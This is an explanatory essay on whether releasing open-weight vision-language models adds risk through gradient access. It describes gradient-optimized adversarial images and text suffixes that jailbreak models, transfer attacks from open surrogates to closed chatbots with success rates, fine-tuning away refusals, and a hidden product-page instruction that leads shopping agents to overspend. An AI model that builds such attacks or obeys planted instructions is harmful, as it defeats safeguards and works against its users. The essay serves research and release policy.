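# Gradient access and the decision to release open-weight multimodal models

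## Weights, gradients and what a release hands over

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download and run it. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, Google's Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4 among its examples. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Anthropic's Claude can be used only through their companies' own interfaces. Many open-weight models now process images as well as text.

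Someone who holds a model's weights can run the model and also compute its gradients, which measure how a small change in each input value or each weight would change the output. Gradients let a person search for a harmful input by optimization, rather than having to write inputs by hand or try many variations. A developer deciding on a release can count this as a drawback, treat it as negligible beside other risks, or give gradient access to only some people.

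### How a model reads an image

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Most have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, typically one list for each small patch. A connector, often called a projector in papers, converts those lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted lists together with the user's question and produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

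In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) used a connector of 50 million weights to join a vision encoder of about 400 million to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model of 743 billion. They trained only the connector. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with pictures, the combined system answered 56.8 percent correctly, against 42.3 percent when the researchers withheld the pictures. It was weak at comparing several images, but it could use a single one. A developer who publishes a text-only model therefore can't assume it will stay text-only, since outsiders can add the ability to read images by training a connector less than a ten-thousandth of the model's size.

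Developers also reuse one another's components. *GroundAnything* (2026) pairs the vision encoder of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, with a small language model built to the Qwen3 design. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose encoder started from Qwen3-VL's. An earlier generation of models used CLIP, a family of encoders trained to match pictures with captions. A published encoder may therefore end up in many systems besides the one it was released with.

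### One loss, two gradients

Training needs a number that measures how far the model's answer is from the wanted one. That number is the loss. For language models it is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the wanted answer:

L(w, x) = −log p(wanted answer | image x, question; weights w)

Suppose the picture shows a red car and the question is what colour the car is. If the model gives "red" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if it gives "red" 0.9, the loss is 0.11. A gradient is the list of rates at which this loss changes as each variable changes slightly while the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing the gradient, works backwards from the loss through the layers and produces the whole list with roughly as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the model.

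The loss depends on both the weights and the image, and one can differentiate it with respect to either. With the image held fixed, the gradient with respect to the weights has one entry per weight. Fine-tuning uses this gradient to move each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, over many examples, until the model's behaviour has changed. Lee and colleagues trained their connector this way. The same procedure can be used for tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal workings to remove safeguards or add abilities.

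With the weights held fixed, the gradient can be taken with respect to the image. It then has one entry for each colour value of each pixel, and following it changes the picture. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, used a loss that depended only on the image. The loss was the negative log probability that a set of frozen models would give harmful answers to harmful requests. The search produced an image file and left the models unchanged.

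An attacker can send an altered image to a model running on anybody's server, whereas altered weights work only on a machine that the attacker controls.

### Why images suit the search better than text

Text comes in discrete tokens. A gradient may show that the loss would fall if a token's internal representation moved slightly in some direction, but usually no token lies at the new position. A search over text therefore has to switch to a real token, check whether that helped, and repeat. Pixel values in an ordinary image file have 256 levels, which is close enough to continuous that small steps along the gradient mostly are not lost to rounding.

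Images also give an attacker far more possible inputs than text does. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) calculated that a 224 by 224 colour image took up the space of 32 tokens in MiniGPT-4, an early open vision-language model. There are about 10^362,507 possible images of that size, compared with about 10^128 texts of 32 words from a 10,000-word dictionary. The larger space makes blind guessing even less likely to work, but it helps an attacker who can use gradients to find which way to change the image at each step. In the same study, the text version of the attack took about 12 times as much computation as the image version.

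Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, compared how often text and image attacks succeed. They tested two text-optimization methods on Vicuna, a chatbot tuned to avoid toxic output, and let each alter up to 30 tokens. The better method succeeded at most 8 percent of the time. Image optimization succeeded every time on all four open vision-language models they attacked. The bar for success was low in both cases, since the output only had to contain a chosen toxic phrase.

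To test whether Vicuna was robust to text attacks or the attack methods were weak, Carlini and colleagues built puzzles on an older model, GPT-2, each with a solution they had already found by brute force. The better method solved 11 percent of them, so the search often failed even when an answer existed. Text methods then improved, and Qi and colleagues note that Zou and colleagues soon published optimized texts that broadly jailbroke language models. Attacks through images are easier than attacks through text, but the difference was largest in 2023.

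### A linear example

A very simple model shows why the direction of a change matters so much. Take a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and let the model compute one score by multiplying each value by a weight and adding up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d, with d = 150,528

The gradient of s with respect to the image is the list of weights. If every value changes by the same small amount e, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, each change raises the score, and the total rise is e × (|w₁| + … + |w_d|). This total grows with the number of values, even though no value moves by more than e. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).

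If the signs are chosen at random instead, most of the pushes cancel. The effect averages zero, and its typical size is e × √(w₁² + … + w_d²). If all the weights have the same magnitude, the aligned change is d/√d = √d, or about 388, times as large as the typical random one.

If every weight has magnitude 0.001 and e is 1/255, one step on the 256-level scale, the aligned change moves the score by 0.59 and the random one by about 0.0015. Repeating the coin tosses hardly helps, because only about one pattern in 3.5 million moves the score by five times the typical amount, and that is still under 2 percent of the shift the gradient produces on the first try.

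Goodfellow and colleagues also tried the method on a real linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 percent to 99 percent when they changed each pixel's value by a quarter of its range. A person would notice the change but could still read the digits.

A real network may fall short of the factor of 388, which is the most that 150,528 values allow and requires equal weights. The factor drops to about 310 if the weights follow a bell curve, and approaches 1 if only a handful of pixels matter. Curvature is a more serious worry, because *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved the square-root gap only for linear classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended it to any classifier whose boundaries between labels are nearly flat, and then tested four trained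 image networks.

Their tests also covered cases between noise and the full gradient by restricting the search for the worst change to a randomly chosen fraction of all directions. With a hundredth of the directions available, the search should in theory need a change ten times as large as the true worst case, and the measured averages came within about 10 percent of that. This is still far better than noise, so a direction only partly aligned with a model's gradient can be useful.

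Attackers without access to a target model can build an attack on a surrogate, an open model whose gradients they can compute, and then try it on the target. Researchers call it transfer when an attack works on a model it wasn't built on. The linear picture explains why transfer is possible in principle, but it gives no estimate of how closely the gradients of two separately trained vision-language models align.

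The linear model leaves out other things too. Its gradient is the same everywhere, but a network's gradient changes with the image, so the attacker has to recompute it. Carlini and colleagues allowed up to 500 steps, and Qi and colleagues took 5,000. A jailbreak also has to produce a whole useful answer, not just push one score past a threshold. The square-root factor varies with image size. The model in the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* accepts pictures from 4,096 to 16.8 million pixels, which would give factors from 111 to about 7,100. These factors don't predict how fragile the model is, since a larger picture may also spread the same information over more values.

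For a release decision, the most important point is that the figure of 388 measures the gradient's advantage over random noise, the weakest alternative. Few attackers would settle for noise. Someone who could see the linear model's score could recover every weight in about 150,000 queries by varying one input value at a time, and an attacker who saw only text answers could write a persuasive request.

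### What each form of access gives

Security researchers call access white-box when a person has the weights and gradients, and black-box when a person can only send inputs and read outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds a grey range in between, where the user gets some internal information such as output probabilities. The table adapts the paper's scheme to the ways companies offer models.

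| Form of access | What the user gets | Gradient with respect to the input | Changes to the weights | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chat | Answers to inputs of the user's choice | No | No | Yes |
| Interface with output probabilities | Answers, plus the probabilities of some candidate tokens | No, though many queries allow an estimate | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning interface | Answers from a version tuned on the user's data | No | Yes, within the developer's limits | Yes |
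| Downloadable weights | The whole model, to run and copy | Yes, exactly | Yes, without limit | No |

With a fine-tuning interface, the developer's servers compute the gradient with respect to the weights and apply it, and the user ordinarily sees neither the gradient nor the weights. The developer can also end this access. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organizations that had never used it. It set a cutoff of July 2 for those without recent use and January 6, 2027 for active customers. Models that customers have already tuned will run only until OpenAI retires the base model. According to the software company Tessl, Google and Anthropic models remained open to managed fine-tuning through cloud platforms.

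Zingg and colleagues point out that once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot take it back, repair their copies, or enforce a filter on what it produces on their machines. They conclude that a developer should test a model before release on the assumption that adversaries will tamper with it.

The bottom row of the table also combines weand gradients. Gradients are computed from the weights, so a developer can't publish the weights and withhold the gradients. To offer gradients without the weights, the developer has to keep the weights and run the computation for others. This is a form of structured access, in which people use a model through an interface that the developer controls. It can be combined with staged release, which widens access in steps and lets the developer stop between them.

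### Who a release can expose

A release can harm people through misuse of the open model, and it can also harm users of products built on that model and users of other models to which an attack transfers. In each case, the relevant measure is marginal risk, meaning the risk the release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible.

Victims of direct misuse may never have used the model themselves. Zingg and colleagues give the example of someone who uses a jailbroken model to learn how to make a biological weapon. They contrast this with ordinary software flaws, where the people at risk are usually those running the program and have good reason to install a fix. Here the attacker is running the model and will keep the vulnerable version. Because the attacker also has the weights, they can search for an image that gets past the model's refusals or fine-tune the refusals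 away.

When a company builds a shopping assistant on a downloaded model, an outsider cannot alter the weights on the company's server but can place a picture or text where the assistant will process it. Carlini and colleagues call this attacker a malicious third party, as opposed to a malicious user, who attacks the model they are talking to. In an example from Zingg and colleagues, a vendor hides instructions on a product page that make shopping agents buy a more expensive item. Unless the company has modified its copy of the model, the attacker can download the same one and compute its exact gradients. Because the attacker cannot change the company's weights, the gradient with respect to the input matters more here than in direct misuse.

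Releasing a model's weights puts users of other models, including closed ones, at risk only if attacks transfer. Zingg and colleagues argue that openness could then lower the security of models in general, although Schaeffer and colleagues found that image jailbreaks rarely transferred. Any harm from attacks that do transfer falls on people who had no dealings with the released model or its developer.

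### Jailbreaks, misperception and attack success rates

These attackers have different goals. Some want a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help it was trained to refuse. Qi and colleagues optimized an image to make a model likely to produce hateful sentences, using only 66 examples. The image also made the model comply with quite different harmful requests.

A misperception attack is a slightly altered image that makes a model report something other than what the image shows. The model can make this error without breaking any rule, for example by describing a cat as a ship in a helpful tone. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) aimed to cause such errors in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*.

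Studies of both kinds report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, but they define success very differently. Liu and colleagues counted an attempt as successful when the model's description mentioned the object they had chosen and the picture was not badly distorted. Schaeffer and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how harmful and how useful the answers were.

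Success rates can mislead even when they are used to compare one jailbreak with another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a published comparison in which one method scored 89 percent and another 31 percent. The higher-scoring method drew 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising, while the other drew only one. A request that works one time in a hundred has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison could not show which method was better. Errors in judging success can also distort the results. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, two systems both had a true rate of 50 percent, but a judge that was 80 percent accurate on each put them at 60 and 46 percent because it made different kinds of mistakes on the two.

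Their analysis covers attacks made through prompts, not those that need the weights, but the chance of success over repeated tries is calculated the same way for both. Even with careful counting, a misperception rate can't be compared with a jailbreak rate, because a model could misname altered pictures nine times in ten and still refuse nearly every harmful request that includes one.

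## The case for counting gradient access against release

The strongest argument for treating gradient access as a cost of release has five premises:

1. Searching with gradients turns up harmful inputs that people would not think of.
2. The search takes computing time more than skill, and anyone can reuse what it finds.
3. Some inputs found on an open model also work on other models, including closed ones.
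4. Part of the resulting harm falls on people who had no say in the release.
5. The developer cannot undo the release.

If all five hold, a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should treat the attacks that gradients make possible, including attacks on other companies' models, as a reason against release.

Under this conclusion, a release can still be justified if its benefits outweigh the harm. If premise 3 is true, a small model with no dangerous knowledge can still serve as a surrogate for attacking a large model that has some. The conclusion therefore applies to more models than the usual worry about open models, which is that a powerful one will help its own users do harm.

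### The 2023 attack on closed chatbots

Parts of the argument predate today's chatbots. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) describes triggers, fixed strings of tokens that cause the same unwanted behaviour whatever text they accompany. Whoever finds a trigger can pass it to people who couldn't have found it themselves. If it also transfers to other models, attacking those models with it doesn't require their gradients.

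Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, applied this idea to chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. They used gradients to find a suffix, a string added after the user's request, that made the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. To make the suffixes work widely, they optimized each one on 25 harmful requests and several open models at once. They used two sizes of Vicuna for two of the suffixes, and added two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot, for a third. None of these models had more than 13 billion weights.

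They then tried the suffixes on closed models with 388 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the model made a reasonable attempt to comply.

| What the researchers sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
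| The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The bottom row has the figures people usually quote. A request counts as a success there if any of the three suffixes worked, or a fourth made by joining them. For PaLM 2, each suffix also got eight tries, so a single request could have up to 32. This is a fair count for an attacker who can keep trying, but it overstates how often one borrowed suffix would work. The paper is also inconsistent, since its text elsewhere gives 87.9 percent for GPT-3.5 and 53.6 percent for GPT-4.

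Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models did so badly because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Earlier work on image classifiers had found that attacks transfer much better between a model and a copy trained on its outputs than between independent models. They proposed testing this by training similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and attacking those. If they are right, the risk of releasing a model depends partly on whose outputs it was trained on, and the company most exposed is the one whose model produced them.

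Another result complicates premise 1. The suffixes were mostly strings that no person would write, but when requests still failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers got it to comply with nearly all of them by rewording the readable part of the prompt, spending up to 30 seconds on each.

The New York Times' *Researchers Poke Holes in Safety Controls of ChatGPT and Other Chatbots* (2023) reported that the researchers were surprised when methods developed on open systems got past the safeguards of closed ones. OODA Loop's extract from the story connects the finding with disagreements among the leading AI companies. Meta released the open-weight Llama 2 the same month. The finding suggested that one company's decision to publish its weights could affect the security of a rival's closed product.

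### How often the suffixes transfer

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the attack with 13 open models and got much weaker results. They optimized three suffixes for each combination of source models and averaged the results, whereas the 2023 figures came from the best suffix or from several together. They also subtracted the share of harmful answers that a model gave without any suffix, so that a model with poor safeguards would not make the attack look more effective than it was.

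Transfer depended heavily on how developers had trained the target model. Some targets had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. On three of these, Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and a version of Starling 7B, suffixes from the 2023 combinations of source models did not increase harmful answers on average. Suffixes made on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-weight version, and vice versa. Even when the researchers optimized suffixes directly on the larger Llama 2, using its exact gradients, harmful answers rose by only 4 percentage points on average.

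Models trained only to imitate good answers were far weaker against the gradient search. One such model, a basic Llama 2 fine-tuned on answers from the preference-trained version, looked nearly as safe as that version on ordinary harmful requests, giving harmful answers 0.2 percent of the time, but the gradient search broke it within a few steps. A closed model's record of refusing plain requests is therefore weak evidence of how exposed it is to attacks built on other models, and the harm from one company's release depends on how other companies trained their models.

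Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They say that their results don't contradict the 2023 ones. They claim that the method doesn't reliably find suffixes that transfer to preference-trained models, because most runs fail and a given set of source models rarely yields a suffix that works on most other models. They don't claim that no such suffix can exist. A later version of the study, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), has a milder title and describes the triggers as "not consistently transferable". The 2024 experiments covered one attack method, and some searches reached the 24-hour limit before finishing.

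This doesn't refute Premise 3, which says only that some inputs transfer. A single working string can do a lot of damage if whoever finds it posts it online. But the expected harm is much smaller if an attacker has to run many failed searches for each success, and smaller still if the string works only on one ageing model. Both studies also tested text attacks on models that are now several generations old, so neither is conclusive about how well image attacks transfer today.

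### The step from transfer to release policy

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, used the 2023 attack in a broader case against releasing the most capable models. They listed three ways published weights help people misuse AI: users can delete the filters around a model, fine-tune it for harmful purposes, and use the weights to build jailbreaks, including ones that work on unmodified copies. On the last, they wrote that "open-sourcing one model can expose the vulnerabilities of others".

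The paper overstated the evidence. It described the suffixes as reliable and as working on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, without mentioning that the best success rate on Claude 2 was 2.1 percent. It came out in November 2023, before Meade and colleagues published their reply.

Transfer is only a small part of their case, though. Their main fear was that future models would help people build weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and that anyone could fine-tune away an open model's safeguards. For these reasons, which would hold even if no attack ever transferred, they recommended that developers keep some highly capable models closed, "at least initially". They thought that existing models had arguably not yet reached the level where the most extreme risks begin.

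Their reasoning is more useful on premises 4 and 5. They noted that a company may gain money, reputation and strategic advantage from publishing a model. Someone harmed by a transferred attack has no say in the release, and the company has little commercial reason to consider them. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and the standard example is factory smoke. A release is harder to stop than smoke, which ends when the factory closes, because it has no "undo" function, as Seger and colleagues put it.

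They also considered the reply that openness helps defenders more than attackers, as it often does in ordinary software. They answered that the balance probably shifts towards attackers as models become more capable, because flaws in AI models are harder to fix. They called this conclusion tentative and expected the balance to vary from model to model.

### The claim that openness affects all models

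In October 2026, Zingg and colleagues gave the fullest version of the argument to date. They wrote that publishing weights may reduce the safety of all models, including those whose developers published nothing. This is the most general form of premise 3, and if true, every release would concern every other developer.

In discussing weights, they give two kinds of evidence relevant to gradients. The first is that white-box attacks are highly effective and can beat the best black-box ones. They cite two studies for this, but neither gives much support to the broader claim. One attacks a model through its internal representations of words, which public interfaces usually don't let a user supply, as Zou and colleagues had pointed out. The other varies the settings a model uses to choose its next word, which requires no gradients. Both studies are reasons to worry about the open model itself.

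Zingg and colleagues say that white-box attacks can transfer "in some cases even to unrelated models". Their evidence about other models consists of two citations, to Zou and colleagues and to HarmBench, a 2024 framework for testing automated attacks. They cite neither the reply by Meade and colleagues nor the mostly negative image results of Schaeffer and colleagues. The evidence they cite shows that transfer can happen, but not that a typical release makes a typical closed model noticeably less safe.

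They also make an argument that does not depend on transfer rates. Finding a weakness in a language model, they say, is now mainly a question of how much computing power someone will pay for. An attacker profits directly from a successful input, so may spend more on the search than a defender. They acknowledge that black-box attacks already succeed often, and that defenders learned much of what they know about closed models' weaknesses from research on open ones. They still judge that attackers gain more, partly because fixing a model is expensive.

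Zingg and colleagues reject any simple rule that open or closed models are safer, and they call for research to measure how much risk open weights add. They also work through three cases. In one, the users want to run and customize a model themselves, and the researchers suggest that publishing the weights may be the best choice, partly because such users can add their own safeguards. They don't count harm to users of other models in any of the three cases, but they should count it in all of them if openness really does lower the security of all models.

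### What would defeat each premise

Premises 1, 2 and 3 are empirical. Premise 1 would fail if people, or language models writing ordinary prompts, could find equally good attacks with the same effort. The half-minute rewordings of 2023 suggest this is possible, but they built on an optimized search, so they don't show what a person could have done without it.

An objector to premise 2 would have to show that working attacks need rare expertise or more computing than most attackers can get. Meade and colleagues thought their searches, which took up to 24 hours each, were already beyond an average attacker, but this seems doubtful because renting a high-end AI chip in 2023 cost about $2 an hour, according to Seger and colleagues. At that price, a day on one chip would have cost about $48, and a day on eight less than $400. Repeated failures would multiply the cost, and choosing good surrogates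 may take skill as well as computing.

Most of the argument's scope depends on premise 3, which would be false if attacks built on open models worked no better against current closed models than an equal number of ordinary attempts. A convincing test would have to cover several attack methods and more than a handful of models. It would also have to include surrogates closely related to the target, since those gave the strongest results in 2023.

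Premise 4 is partly factual and partly moral. If attacks developed on the open model did not transfer to closed models, they would not harm users of closed models, but misuse of the open model could still harm other people. Evidence that jailbreaks give attackers nothing they can use against others would rule out that harm too. No experiment could refute the moral part, which is that a developer owes outsiders some consideration.

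Premise 5 is nearly certain as a statement about files, but the harm from transfer lasts only as long as the attacks work. Zou and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing and expected their examples to stop working. If closed developers could block new attacks about as fast as people found them, with little disruption to ordinary users, a permanent release would damage other models only temporarily.

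All five premises could be true and the marginal risk of a particular release could still be close to zero, if attackers could already do the same things with models that others had published.

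## The case that gradient access adds little risk

There are three independent arguments that a new release adds little risk even if gradient attacks work. People who hold a model's weights can remove its safeguards directly, so they don't need optimized inputs. Attackers who want a surrogate model can already download one, and nobody can withdraw it. Attackers can also get past the safeguards of closed models without gradients.

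### Removing the safeguards directly

Someone who downloads a model to misuse it can fine-tune away its refusals and then ask in plain words, which is simpler than searching for an image that gets past them. An estimate cited in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, put the cost of doing this to a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 at under $200. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that an attacker can even prompt the model to write the harmful training examples. Only one person has to do the fine-tuning, because once they post the altered copy, people with no technical skill can run it.

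This argument implies that the gradient with respect to the image is of little extra use to someone who also has the gradient with respect to the weights. Gradients can still be harmful, because fine-tuning uses them too. A developer who accepts the argument has less reason to worry about optimized images and more reason to worry about tampering, which the same release makes possible.

### Surrogates that are already public

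Developers cannot recall the open-weight models they have already released, any more than they could recall a new one. CLIP and many open vision-language models are already on private computers around the world. The French company Mistral AI distributed its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed to avoid control by any one party. If a developer withheld a new model, attackers would therefore still have all the earlier ones.

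Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, put the general point into a formula. Suppose an attacker who can't get a withheld model finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that they still lack one after t years is e^(−λt), so releasing the model immediately raises their expected capability at that date by

q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to them. Commey's baseline gives well-resourced attackers a rate of 0.95 per year. Release then adds 39 percent of q as measured after one year and 15 percent after two. These rates are assumptions, not measurements. For opportunists, who would hardly look for a substitute, λ is close to zero and release adds nearly all of q.

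Commey was modelling dangerous capabilities such as finding software flaws, but the formula also applies to surrogates. If an older open model works just as well, everyone has a substitute from the first day and the new release adds nothing, even for opportunists. But Commey points out that a model may be an adequate substitute for some tasks and not others, and an older surrogate might work against older closed models but not newer ones. The argument therefore depends on how much adding surrogates improves attacks in practice.

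### Attacking closed models without gradients

The NTIA noted that users get past the safeguards of closed models with creative prompts, sometimes by following instructions found online, or by fine-tuning through the company's interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) found that developers had made their models more robust but that attackers still succeeded at a high rate. If attackers can already get what they want with text prompts, an optimized image may save them some effort without making any new harm possible.

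One weakness of this argument is that companies can monitor attempts to attack their closed models. Bengio and colleagues warn that malicious actors may use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed models, and that these flaws are harder to find using the closed models alone because providers monitor and control use. An attacker who uses an open-weight model as a surrogate can do most of the search in private and send the company only the finished attack.

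The argument also holds only while other attacks remain easy. If companies fix the weaknesses that written prompts exploit, gradients will become more valuable to attackers.

The three arguments are least convincing for products built on the released model. Outsiders can't tamper with a company's copy, and older surrogate models don't give them its exact gradients. Instructions hidden in a web page's text may also work against these products, so the third argument still partly applies. But Bengio and colleagues note that developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its vulnerability to adversarial attacks.

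### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed testing claims like these by estimating marginal risk relative to closed models and older technology such as web search. They adapted their six-step framework from threat modelling in computer security. Here is how each step would apply to a new open vision-language model that attackers might use as a surrogate against a closed one.

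1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst specifies the harm, the attacker and the attacker's resources. In this case someone optimizes an image on the new model and sends it to the closed one, hoping for a jailbreak. Misperception attacks would need their own analysis. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that risk assessments routinely leave the attacker vague, although a hobbyist and a state agency would use different methods.
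2. **Assess the existing risk.** This includes everything attackers can already do with older surrogates, written jailbreaks and repeated queries.
3. **Assess the existing defences.** The closed model has been trained to refuse, and its provider can filter inputs and outputs, monitor use and close accounts.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** The analyst estimates how much more often, or how much more cheaply, attackers would succeed if they had the new model as well.
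5. **Consider how easily defenders could respond.** The closed model's provider can download the new model too, build attacks on it and train its own model to resist them.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The answer could change if the new model learned from the closed model's outputs, or if the closed model became harder to attack in other ways.

The fourth step is the hardest, and it requires more evidence than a transfer rate. Suppose existing methods work on 40 of 100 harmful requests, and images optimized on the new model work on 30. If all 30 are among the 40, the release adds nothing. If the two sets are unrelated, the images should also work on about 18 of the 60 requests that used to fail, raising the total to 58. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a study reports only the 30. A better test would give attackers the same time and number of tries with and without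 the new model.

An ordinary release probably adds little risk, because attackers have substitutes and providers of closed models can prepare. A model closely related to a widely used closed one could be an exception.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed two cases themselves. They judged that open models added little risk in automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had other tools and defenders could use the models too. But they found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people. Users could fine-tune open image generators to depict a particular person, many of these models ran on a phone or laptop, and there were already victims.

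They also checked seven earlier misuse studies against the framework and found six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. They stressed that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed. A lack of evidence for marginal risk is not evidence that the risk is low. None of the seven kinds of misuse they surveyed was an attack on another AI model, so applying the framework to surrogates goes beyond their cases. They added that the framework isn't enough to decide on a release, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers.

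### The NTIA's advice in 2024

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI asked for advice on models with widely available weights. The NTIA collected 332 public comments and reported in July 2024. It counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- Models with published weights pose more of the risk than comparable models without them.
- Large general-purpose models pose more of it than smaller models or other technologies do.
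- Future releases would add to the risk that already published models create.

Attacks through surrogates would have trouble meeting the last two conditions. The agency gave models with fewer than 10 billion weights as examples of smaller models, so an attack that works equally well from a 7-billion-weight surrogate would fail the second condition. The third condition excludes any attack for which existing surrogates are good enough.

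The NTIA did consider transfer, writing that experiments with open weights could reveal ways to exploit closed models because the two can share properties. Its support was a footnote, which cited Seger and colleagues for a jailbreak that worked on Llama 2, GPT-4 and Claude, but gave no success rates.

It concluded that the government should not restrict the publication of weights "at this time". It found the evidence too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in future. It argued that a ban would hamper the research needed to find out, and recommended that the government monitor risks and prepare to act. It also warned that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to release another, and that evidence for restrictions might appear only after dangerous models had been released. This advice to wait and monitor the risks is weaker than a finding that open weights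 add little risk.

Two years later, the evidence was still limited. Bengio and colleagues, whose report makes no policy recommendations, present marginal risk as one way to assess open releases and say that estimating it is complex and depends on context. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones.

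### Small additions and a moving baseline

The main objection is that judging each release on its own can lead to an outcome that nobody would have approved at the start. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound into a large one even if each looks acceptable. For example, if every release raised a risk by 2 percent over the previous level, 35 releases would double it.

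The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition, calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends setting a stable limit on tolerable risk first. In the same example, a limit of 1.5 times the original risk level would block the 21st release, even though that release would raise risk by no larger a percentage than the first.

The size of the marginal risk also depends on the baseline. Compared with today's open models, a new surrogate may add almost nothing. Compared with offering the same model only through an interface, publishing it adds exact gradients. Compared with a world in which nobody had published a vision-language model, it makes attacks built on one possible. Kapoor and colleagues allow for more than one baseline, including hypothetical ones, and Zhang notes that analysts often struggle to agree on one. If analysts always use the current open models as the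 baseline, each release makes the next one look safer.

Tse and colleagues, whose framework is a joint project of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, hold that a model adds minimal risk if it merely reproduces what is already cheap and accessible. They accept that risks can compound, so they propose that developers periodically review whether the combined trend in capabilities calls for a different release threshold. They would also apply lighter checks to models well below the frontier. Lighter checks make sense for misuse of the model itself, but a weak model can still be a useful surrogate for attacking other models, and a review of capabilities alone could miss a growing risk from such transfer.

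Defenders can also reply that one developer's restraint achieves little if everyone else keeps publishing. On this view, a large cumulative risk is a reason for a common limit but gives a single developer little reason to hold back alone. The reply is sound if the models are interchangeable. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, so the cumulative risk keeps growing.

This problem may be less likely with surrogates than with dangerous capabilities. Each new surrogate will add less risk than the last if new surrogates mostly produce attacks that older ones could have produced. But the added risk may not shrink if new surrogates keep producing attacks that work on new closed models when attacks from older surrogates don't.

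### Lambert and the cyber risks of October 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos with warnings about its ability to find and exploit software flaws. That autumn, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has argued for open models, compared his view of marginal risk with events. The dispute was about model capabilities rather than gradients. Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos's weights had become public. He thought there would have been more security incidents but no step change in risk. His main evidence was that Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which he considered equally capable, had been downloadable for over a month with little visible effect.

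A wave of disclosures of critical software vulnerabilities, which people called "Black October", followed within weeks. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his claim but wrote that he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for the costly, forced change he now expected in how the industry works with software. He also discussed an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. Lambert noted that finding such a flaw is only one step in a real attack, since the attacker still has to get people to visit the page.

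The disclosures don't show how much open weights contributed, because closed models can also find flaws and defenders report many of the flaws they find. But the disclosures are a reason to distrust a low estimate based on one quiet month. Automated vulnerability discovery is also where Kapoor and colleagues found little marginal risk in 2024. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improvements in models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

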